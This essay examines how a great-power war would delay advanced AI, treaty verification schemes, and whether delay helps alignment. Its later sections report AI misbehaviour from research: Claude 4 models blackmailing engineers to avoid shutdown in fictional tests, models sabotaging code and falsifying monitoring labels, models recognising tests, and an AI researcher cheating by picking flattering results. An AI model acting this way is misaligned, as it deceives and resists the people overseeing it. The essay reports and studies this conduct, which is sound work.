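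AI now does much of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. These AI researchers run on the same scarce chips as everything else, so a surviving laboratory would have to choose between using its chips to develop new methods and using them to train a model.

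Countries that have relied on copying the leaders would slow down further. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If the war destroyed the leading laboratories, there would be nobody to copy. Survivors would therefore start with open-weight models only a short time behind the leading ones, but would improve them more slowly than that short lag suggests.

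Scarcity could also push researchers to find efficiencies that a rich company would not bother with, and a government that thought its survival depended on AI would give them whatever chips it had. Twofold progress a year seems a reasonable guess after a limited war in which at least one major government wanted AI badly. If no government did, and the researchers moved to other work, progress might almost stop.

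### How long each kind of war would delay the choice

The table puts these pieces together. The times are guesses, and they assume that somebody is trying to rebuild.

| Severity | Running models from before the war | Training models as good as the best from before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | Almost at once, wherever there is power | Several months to 7 years |
| Nuclear war with surviving states | Months to a few years | 5 to 20 years |
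| Civilisational collapse | Probably never, unless chips and copies last | Many decades to centuries |

The lower figure for a limited war applies to a country that keeps a few large data centres and the people who ran them. The upper figure is close to the worked example in which 1% of chips survive and efficiency doubles each year. Neither recovery would require new chip plants, so the slow recovery of Taiwan's industry would limit progress beyond pre-war AI more than it would delay a return to it.

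After a nuclear war, governments would have to feed people and restore electricity before they could spare much power for a data centre. High-altitude explosions might also have burned out chips in places that missiles had not hit. But some countries would be nearly undamaged, and one that already had data centres could become a leading AI power within a few years simply because the others were in ruins. The time needed to rebuild advanced AI therefore varies widely depending on which countries escape serious damage.

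After a collapse, hard disks and memory chips would lose their data over years or decades, and the last AI chips would fail long before anyone could make another. Books might preserve the general idea of a neural network and the knowledge that such machines had once worked, but people would have to rebuild the chemical, optical and electrical industries before they could put that knowledge to practical use.

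### Restraint as rebuilding gets cheaper

For the first year or two after a limited war, a government would give up little by promising not to rebuild, since it could not rebuild much anyway. Each year after that, it would give up more by keeping the promise and could break it more easily. If the computation needed to train a given model halved every year, a training run that once took 10^26 operations would take about 10^23 after ten years. A hundred H100s could finish it in four weeks. By then, rivals would have to worry about secret projects that might fit in a room in a hospital or a bank, instead of needing a giant building with its own power station.

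The number of possible builders would also grow. Perhaps only two or three governments could train a leading model soon after the war, but ten years later dozens of governments and many companies might be able to. More rivals make restraint harder, as in the earlier game-theory example, and falling costs would add rivals even if nobody's intentions changed.

Before the war in Iran, members of an online forum debated whether coordination not to build advanced AI gets easier or harder over time. Cheaper computing and a growing number of developers make it harder. So does the growing value of AI, since people give up a distant benefit more readily than a close one. But arguments about the danger may become more widely accepted with time, and better surveillance would make cheating easier to catch. Better computer security would also help, because a government that held back would worry less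 about someone stealing its work. One participant added that the world's general ability to cooperate could decline, which would make coordination on AI harder too.

A war would change the balance between these reasons. People would widely accept the danger at once instead of over decades, and the destruction of most of the chips would temporarily reverse years of falling costs. But the fear would probably be greatest at the start and then fade, while costs would fall again every year. Surveillance would recover too, though satellites are of little help in finding a hundred chips. An agreement would therefore be easiest to check in the first few years, but hatred of the enemy would also be strongest then.

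Pessimists often argue that restraint by the leading powers would only delay advanced AI unless progress in both chips and methods stopped everywhere. A war would come closer to stopping both than any peacetime policy has. Afterwards, progress in chips would be easier to hold back, because a new chip plant takes years to build, needs machines from one Dutch company, and would be impossible to hide. But a few researchers with modest equipment could keep improving methods almost anywhere.

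But governments would want chip plants for reasons other than AI. The first plant in Arizona makes processors for Apple's products and AMD's servers as well as AI chips, and armies need advanced chips for radar and missiles. A government could sincerely renounce advanced AI and still rebuild most of the industry it would need if it later changed its mind.

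## What a treaty would require, and how likely one is

A government that rebuilt its chip plants for radar and missiles would have to convince its recent enemy that the chips were not also training advanced AI. The most detailed plan for doing this is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence until people know how to align it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, based largely on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It was written for peacetime, and a war would make some of it easier to carry out and much of it harder.

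The treaty would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until building it was safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first, the two would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Either could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let others continue, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A war that ruined both countries' AI industries could leave a third country ahead by the time it ended, so the former enemies would need that country's agreement from the start.

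### Limits on training

The draft forbids using more than 10^24 operations to train a model. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computing required. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, at the site, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

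These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best in the world in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods get more from the same computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The newer *Rosetta Stone* study estimates a faster fall, to a sixth each year. Even at the slower rate, after three years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as one of about 2.7 × 10^25 does at the start. Negotiators after a war would probably need an even lower limit.

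The limit on further training might matter most, since survivors with few chips would probably improve a saved open-weight model instead of training a new one. It would also be easy to break. By the draft's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would fit in a cupboard, take about a week to do 10^22 operations, so they would reach 10^23 in about ten weeks. However, they have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, too little for the weights of Kimi K3, which take up 1.56 terabytes. A group with only 16 chips would have to use a weaker model or find more chips.

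### Finding the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

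Large clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The table uses the draft's estimates, which assume chips run at half their top speed.

| Size of cluster (in H100s) | Time to do 10^24 operations | Expected time to register all such clusters | How a foreign government might find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 1 day | Satellites, power use |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1 day | Satellites, power use |
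| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 days | Sales records, informants |
| 100 | 4 months | 100 days | Sales records, informants |
| 16 | 2 years | Up to 2 years | Sales records, informants |

Even in peacetime, then, governments might not find the smallest clusters before the 120 days ran out.

After a war there would be fewer large data centres to watch, but the chips would be much harder to account for. Investigators would normally start by comparing several years of sales records from companies such as Nvidia and Dell with what each country had declared. A war could destroy many of those records, and it would leave many thousands of chips under rubble. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, and nobody could do that for chips that had burned in a missile strike two years earlier. A government could claim that its missing chips had all been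 in the bombed buildings, and its enemy would have no way to check.

Suppose a country owned chips equivalent to 2 million H100s before the war and could prove what had happened to 95% of them. The missing 5% would amount to 100,000 H100s, enough to exceed the main training limit in an afternoon. Running them all together would be hard to hide, because at 700 watts each they would draw 70 megawatts before cooling. But a government could keep them in storage until it was ready to abandon the treaty.

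Even an honest government might not know where its chips were. Smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China by late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, warns that China could not prove good faith if it could not find its own smuggled chips. The United States, he says, would assume that they were in a secret project. Many governments would have this problem after a war, because armies would have moved chips out of cities and companies would have hidden them from looters and tax collectors.

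Destruction would help a treaty by slowing down any country that broke it. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping all AI chips and the plants that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. The researchers decided against this because people benefit from using today's models. A war might destroy some of the chips and plants anyway, but the earlier estimates suggest that a country with some surviving chips could train models as good as the pre-war ones within several years.

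### Watching the chips in use

New chips would be easier to track than old ones. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the plant to a declared data centre, and plants that refused inspection would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year. If Taiwan's plants were gone, inspectors might have only a handful of sites to cover. But those sites would also make chips for the military, and few governments would want a recent enemy's inspectors to see how many missile chips they were making.

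Inspectors would also need to distinguish running an old model, which the treaty allows, from training a new one. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they run one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between the chips, which would let a data centre answer users' questions but make large training runs impractical. They could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

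Chips that reported their own use securely would make many of these visits unnecessary. Scher and colleagues expect such chips to take two to five years to develop in peacetime, and a damaged industry would probably need longer. Until then, the treaty would depend on foreign inspectors working inside the surviving data centres, where they could identify targets for the next war. The draft allows more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites. That exception might be acceptable when most data centres serve ordinary customers, but after a war governments might call nearly all of them sensitive.

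### Limits on research

Limiting chips would not be enough on its own, because research keeps reducing the number a dangerous model needs. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts the design of faster AI chips and methods for training one model across many small, scattered clusters. Researchers could still work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

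Governments would have to watch relatively few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and note that many people believe only a few hundred of them are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these staff, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as a centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists.

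That last idea might work well after a war, when many researchers would need a job and a safe place to live. The interviews would be much harder to arrange. Many researchers would have worked on secret military projects, and their governments would not want enemy officials to question them. Some would be dead or missing, and a government could falsely report a researcher dead to hide that they were still working.

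A bigger problem has appeared since MIRI published the draft in November 2025. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors needed to look mainly for training. They warned that once models could do a substantial part of that research, inspectors would also have to control how people used them, which is more intrusive and may not be possible. METR found that by late 2026 AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. If copies of such models survived a war, a government could use them to look for better training methods in a data centre that obeyed every limit on training. The draft's ban on research would still apply, but interviews with human researchers would not be enough to enforce it.

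### Inspections, outsiders and withdrawal

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any suspected site. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the draft requires the Executive Council to approve each inspection unanimously beforehand, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on satellites, spies and people inside the blocking country who were willing to talk. The draft offers such people asylum, but after a war, many citizens would see anyone who gave information to the enemy as a traitor.

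Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then with cyberattacks or by seizing its chips, and as a last resort by bombing the site. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind or treat it as aggression.

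That promise would be very hard to get after a war that began with strikes on data centres, because it would legalise the act that started the fighting. The draft includes safeguards against abuse. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it had hit and why, and could not use the attack to annex land or overthrow a government. The Executive Council would judge whether the attack had been necessary, but if the attacker were one of the Council's two members, it could veto a finding against itself.

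A member could leave the treaty after a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT. The departing member would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and the others could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules are hard to enforce and cite North Korea's departure from the NPT. They also suggest stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

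### Plan A, a slowdown that a country could undo

Mutual switches are central to the main rival proposal, Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announced in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the proposal's call for a "verified slowdown", and the sympathetic review *total research transparency would be nice* calls it basically an arms control deal.

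Under Plan A, companies would keep developing AI until it matched top human experts in the mid-2030s, then stop and use it to work out how to align stronger AI. Countries that adopted Plan A after a war would still be rebuilding advanced AI, but more slowly and in view of each other. Survivors who wanted to give up the technology would need something closer to MIRI's draft, but governments that could not agree to that might accept Plan A as a compromise.

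The plan relies on companies publishing how they train their models and what is happening in their research data centres, almost as it happens. They would keep the weights and their customers' conversations private. Rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists could then spot a dangerous experiment within days, whereas a government auditor who visits once a month might miss it.

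Openness would also help anyone running a secret project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates how much secret projects and outsiders would learn under three versions of the rule.

| Version | Share of AI progress that secret projects could copy | Share of safety information that outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish code and methods | 38% | 90% |
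| Isolated auditors publish approved findings | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors report almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The AI Futures Project recommends the first version. Governments coming out of a war would probably prefer the third, because they would worry more about helping the enemy than about informing scientists. They might also own the laboratories by then, and military laboratories rarely publish their methods. A reader commenting on the Plan A announcement argued that a government convinced of AI's dangers would take over the companies before making any deal with China. War would make such a takeover more likely.

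The plan's other unusual feature is a way to undo progress if the deal collapses. During the slowdown countries would keep building data centres, so if they went back to racing, they could race much faster than before. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the other's new chips. One method is to design chips that stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. Another is to build new American data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the data centres beside it, and the staff would wreck the chips before they left. Both sides would then have only a smaller reserve of chips that they had agreed on in advance.

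Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, doubted that either side would carry out the threat. By then both economies would depend heavily on AI, and a government that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. Kokotajlo conceded that other countries might hold back if they thought the new AI was probably safe.

The threat would be more believable after a war, since both sides would already have destroyed data centres and neither economy would depend much on AI. Few old data centres would remain outside the arrangement, so new ones would soon hold a large share of the world's chips. But each government would have to place its most valuable industry within its enemy's reach, which would be hard for a country that has just been bombed to accept.

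Another objection, raised in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the plan has no procedures for making decisions, although it explains how governments would see each other's computing and threaten to destroy it. In the interview, Kokotajlo expected governments to settle disagreements about what was safe by ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, but former enemies would have little trade left to threaten.

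### Would a state that understood the danger still race?

Supporters of both plans assume that governments could come to want a deal. Hendrycks and colleagues call reciprocal restraint implausible because armed forces want the same capabilities that make AI hazardous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply that no state that understood the danger would race to build a superintelligence, because it would kill everyone, including the winners. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to stop, but they think even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to do so once leaders believed in it.

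Both sides could be right, since they are talking about different kinds of AI. Generals want systems that find targets and break into enemy networks, but not ones that ignore orders. MIRI's draft partly separates the two, because it would let armies keep running the models they already had, including those they had fought with, while forbidding stronger ones such as superintelligence. But the next model would also be better at finding targets, and nobody knows in advance which model will be the first that people cannot control.

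A war over who would lead in AI would strengthen the case that Hendrycks and colleagues make, because commanders would have seen AI win battles and no one would have seen it escape control. If an AI had started the war on its own, Yudkowsky and Soares would have the stronger case, provided both governments accepted the evidence. Even then, each government might still trust its own engineers to build an AI that stayed under control.

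Kokotajlo offers a little evidence from about 100 war games his team has run, in which players take the part of governments and companies. In a good number of them, though not most, the United States and China agreed to unplug their data centres, usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had already escaped control. The players had nothing real at stake, and they cooperated because an AI threatened all sides. But the exercises suggest that people playing rivals can change course very quickly when they are frightened enough.

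His historical example is the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials worked together constantly, although their countries had been close to enemies and kept spying on each other. Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union made that alliance possible almost overnight. An AI that attacked both countries might also bring them together, but a war between the two would leave each seeing the other as its main enemy.

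A war could remove one obstacle to a deal. Kokotajlo guesses that in peacetime the United States would be the more reluctant side, because it is ahead and may think it can win. If the war destroyed both countries' data centres, neither would have a lead to protect.

The plan's supporters do not think a deal is likely even in peacetime. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, and one of its members estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. Together, these figures imply a 2.5–10% chance that governments adopt a deal and it remains largely intact a decade later. The co-author who wrote about the plan's surprising features estimates a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake the open ones, although the team expects such a project to control only about 0.5% of the world's computing power.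 These estimates all come from a few people who want the plan to succeed.

Nobody seems to have published similar odds for a treaty after a great-power war. Fear would probably make leaders more willing to sign, but missing chips, lost records and military secrecy would make it harder to check that the other side was complying. If the war was between states and no AI acted on its own, a full ban seems less likely than in peacetime. If both sides accepted that an AI had started the war, a ban seems more likely, though they would still have to find the missing chips.

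### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft all at once, though it thinks an alarming crisis or a near miss could prompt rapid action. In one possible path described by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese leaders would first declare some uses of AI off limits, such as cyberattacks on power grids. Their officials would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits, test ways to check them and sign a treaty only after taking these steps.

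By December 2026 the two governments had taken a few small steps along this path. The year's best-known agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is not one of them. China is not a party to it. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is also not specifically about superintelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI, and on 29 September, the day of the signing, the president ordered federal agencies to use it.

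The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities, stop the models from hacking other systems, and have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that this was working. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not limit the power of the models anyone may build, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". At the signing, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

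Earlier in 2026, the heads of three rival AI companies called for a slowdown, but their call committed nobody to anything. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for slowing AI down, but the accord he signed contains no slowdown.

The talks between the United States and China matter more for a treaty. Before President Xi visited Washington in late September, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Xi called for AI to stay under human control. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This channel resembles part of the second stage of MIRI's path. Aalok Mehta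 of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that its usefulness will depend on who answers and how seriously each government takes it.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting.

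The most specific result is the unwritten understanding on human control of military AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the understanding also rules out AI carrying out major military actions on its own. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

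| Step | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House Accord | Trump and six companies signed it, but it is voluntary and has no penalties |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The governments announced them, with no limits on AI |
| Human control of military AI | Bessent reported it, but no written statement includes it |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump mentioned them without details |
| Companies' call for a slowdown | A public appeal with no commitments |

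None of these steps limits AI training or provides for counting chips or inspecting data centres. At a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, predicts that AI mistakes will keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

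A great-power war could be that error, but it would probably also end the dialogue and leave nobody to answer the incident channel. Governments would then have to negotiate through neutral countries or at ceasefire talks, where prisoners, borders and food would come first. They would do better if they had already tested ways to check data centres and had kept chip registers, with copies stored somewhere safe. As of December 2026 they had not agreed to keep such registers.

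## Whether delay would make alignment easier or harder

A war that wrecked the world's data centres would delay advanced AI even without a treaty, and voluntary restraint could add more years. The extra time would make AI safer only if people used it to learn how to align it. They would learn far less in a decade if most of the researchers had died or moved to weapons work than if they were working in well-funded laboratories.

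Suppose that in peacetime 1,000 people would work on alignment for the four years before someone built superintelligence, for a total of 4,000 person-years. If a war postponed superintelligence by another 11 years but left only 200 people working on alignment, they would put in 3,000 person-years over the 15 years, on worse equipment. These numbers are invented, and they don't account for the time a long delay would give to research that nobody can hurry, such as watching how an AI system behaves over several years of use.

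### How far the risk might fall

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under "Plan D" and about 7% under "Plan A", according to the forum post *The current bottleneck is political will*. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, much like the AI Futures Project's proposal of the same name.

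It is hard to tell how much of that improvement would come from time alone. If the slowdown lasted ten years and caused all of the improvement, each year would cut the risk by about 17%. But the post attributes most of the fall to political will, which would give researchers more time and also make companies use known safety measures that they neglect because of competition. A war would cause the delay without the agreement, and governments racing to rebuild would probably neglect the same measures for the same reason.

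Some readers of *AI 2040* wanted a longer slowdown than the ten years the AI Futures Project proposes. One preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily while letting research on methods continue, which might make the slowdown last 15 to 30 years. A war that destroyed chip plants would also restrict supply, although a determined government could probably train models as good as the pre-war ones much sooner than that.

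Another reader pointed out that the plan slows AI only so that alignment research can get ahead of it. A war would slow both, and might well slow alignment research more, because a government short of chips and engineers would be tempted to put safety second.

### What people could do with the extra years

One of the scenario's authors, replying to readers, listed ways the world might be better prepared for superintelligence in a few decades. Developers might have to show that a system was safe, instead of critics having to show that it was dangerous. Engineers might have built open-source lie detectors, or ways to monitor computers without exposing private data. Both inventions would be especially useful to former enemies, who would have secrets to protect and would distrust each other. But a rich country at peace could develop them more easily than a country recovering from war.

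A reader suggested using the delay to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about superintelligence. The author thought this almost impossible for most people within 30 years, and worried that smarter people might build superintelligence faster. Raising intelligence would presumably take even longer in a world with damaged hospitals and universities.

A long delay might also lead to different kinds of AI. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, today's language models are "grown, not built", meaning that researchers run data through a neural network until it works, and nobody really knows how. Some theorists hope to find designs that are easier to align. A reader of *AI 2040* argues that their work will need almost no computing for a few more decades. If that is right, a war that destroyed most of the world's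 chips would hold back the large AI companies much more than the theorists, provided the theorists survived and still had funding.

But a new design could make the danger worse if it needed so little computing that inspectors could not find the projects using it. Nobody knows whether researchers could develop such a design soon. A participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* takes the long failure to build brain-like AI as evidence that it is quite hard, though advances in neuroscience might make it easier. Another reader of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on a lot of computing, so a shortage of chips would slow that progress too.

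### What alignment research would lose

Few people do alignment research. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety work, estimates that one branch has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff, who analyze the parts of AI models to find out how they work. A war could scatter or kill most of them even if no one targeted them.

The remaining researchers would also need large models to study, because findings about small models often don't carry over to large ones. In 2023 researchers discovered that combinations of neurons in a 512-neuron model represented recognisable concepts, such as God. By 2025, methods that had worked on such simple models were failing on real language models, and different teams were producing different maps of the same AI.

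Later work suggests that large models may be easier to understand than small ones. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, estimated that about 90% of the neuron signals in a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B had one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important but far from enough to solve alignment. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model that fits on a single H100 GPU, so survivors could continue this line of research with very little equipment.

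Other problems appear only in more capable models. For example, some models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes it hard to know how they would behave at other times. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses an attempt by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic to counteract this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting the model's internal signals. That experiment requires a model capable enough to recognise a test. New models also keep showing new faults. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies from summer 2026 in which frontier models from several developers did things such as sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AIs. Survivors without frontier models would be safer for the time being, but they would not discover further faults of this kind until someone built new models.

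Survivors might also lose the help that AI now gives to alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Claude searched the literature, proposed a remedy, trained a model, tested the result and tried again. Depending on the problem, it closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On deception it closed 85%, while six experienced researchers averaged 20%. Unlike Claude, the researchers could not test and revise their proposals.

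Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, in an early version that lacked most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. The best method used only about 2,000 training examples.

Some of this work would be possible after a limited war. Claude practised its remedies for deception on Gemma-2-2B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and across the ten problems its methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it practised on. But a superintelligence would probably be far more capable than any of these models, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* warns that success on ten narrow tests does not solve alignment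 as a whole.

AIs that do research also need supervision. A monitor found that Claude had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research records, for instance by picking the most flattering results. After a war, too few experts might be left to notice such cheating.

Secrecy would make mistakes even harder to catch. Under Plan A, outsiders would see the research and could warn of a dangerous experiment. In a secret military project, only a few colleagues could check the work, and they would be under pressure from commanders to finish the system. Each country would also have to solve alignment separately, and a country that succeeded would still be in danger from a rival that had not.

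### What researchers know that is worth saving

The loss would be smaller if survivors could write down the most useful findings and apply them later. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a finding. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations, which had been enough when people mostly chatted with AI but not once models began to use software tools and act on their own.

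Training the model on thousands of similar tests in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. In the most efficient training, which was quite different from the tests, the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. This achieved the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

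Survivors could easily preserve the main lesson, which is to teach a model why an action is right as well as which action is right. They could also record that training a model on a test may improve its score without making it safer in other situations. Applying the lesson would be harder because Claude wrote the training conversations and then rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written statement of its principles. Without that rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

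If no well-behaved model survived, people might have to write the examples themselves. The best set of examples contained roughly 2 million words (3 million tokens). A hundred people writing 1,000 words a day could produce that much in a month, so the amount of writing would be manageable, but they would also need to know what good examples look like. Kutasov and colleagues learned this by training models on many versions of the data. If survivors built a very different kind of AI, lessons about language models might not apply to it.

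The war could also affect future models through the text they learn from. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude misbehaved partly because its training data included a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. When they trained a model on invented stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's principles, its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. After a war blamed on AI, people would write many more stories about dangerous machines, including true ones, and new models might imitate those machines.

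OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives some reason to worry less about this. OpenAI found that a model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in similar situations, but that this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their stories about good AIs lasted through later training. The two companies used different models and documents, so it is unclear which result better applies to models trained after a war.

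### A fast restart

A long pause in AI development can create an overhang of unused capacity, such as idle chips or untried methods, that allows AI to advance suddenly when the pause ends. In a peacetime pause, factories might keep making chips that nobody was allowed to use for advanced AI. A war would at first reduce the overhang by destroying chips, but the overhang could grow again if governments refrained from building advanced AI while industry recovered.

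Suppose that 1% of AI chips survived, then doubled in number every two years because factories, hospitals and armies wanted them. After 14 years there would be 28% more chips than before the war. If methods had also become 30% more efficient each year, a government that broke the ban could use the equivalent of about 50 times the pre-war computing. The equation in the *Rosetta Stone* study implies that the government's first large model could beat the best pre-war model by 0.66 points. That is more than 60% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which developers took over two years to close in many small steps.

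The size of the jump in capability matters because developers find many faults by releasing a slightly better model and seeing what goes wrong. Anthropic's safety training did not work well for models that used tools, but the company discovered this before those models were powerful enough to do much harm. After a long pause, developers might discover a similar fault in a far more capable system. A government that had just broken a ban would also hurry, since its rivals would start building as soon as they found out.

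However, people who have searched the history of other technologies have found few clear cases of large overhangs, with land speed records as a partial exception. In an online debate, one participant cited the US Navy, which built few ships between the world wars while aircraft kept improving, and then added 27 large aircraft carriers by 1945. Another replied that the Navy built so many because it was at war, so the example was weak evidence about the effect of the earlier limits. Even with an overhang, AI would be less advanced after the jump than if nobody had paused, but the last few years of progress would come much faster.

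### What would be left after a collapse

Alignment papers and some of the researchers who wrote them would survive a limited war, but both might be lost in a civilisational collapse. MacAskill thinks that people who rebuilt AI a century or more later would probably have very little of today's alignment knowledge, unless someone made a special effort to save it.

Most of that knowledge is in digital files, which would decay over years or decades without power and maintenance. The software company GitHub has stored copies of computer code in the Arctic on film that should last 500 to 1,000 years. Researchers have also experimented with storing data in quartz glass and DNA, but a poor society would struggle to build the equipment to read either one.

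A surviving file would be useless without a computer that could run it. Capacitors dry out, solder cracks, and some software will not start unless it can contact its maker's servers.

The practical skill of alignment researchers would be even harder to preserve. They know which training tricks work, how to interpret strange behaviour and why earlier attempts failed, and much of this is not in any paper. Millions of people know how to grow food, so that skill would probably survive a catastrophe that killed 90% of humanity, but the same catastrophe would kill most alignment researchers and leave the rest struggling to stay alive.

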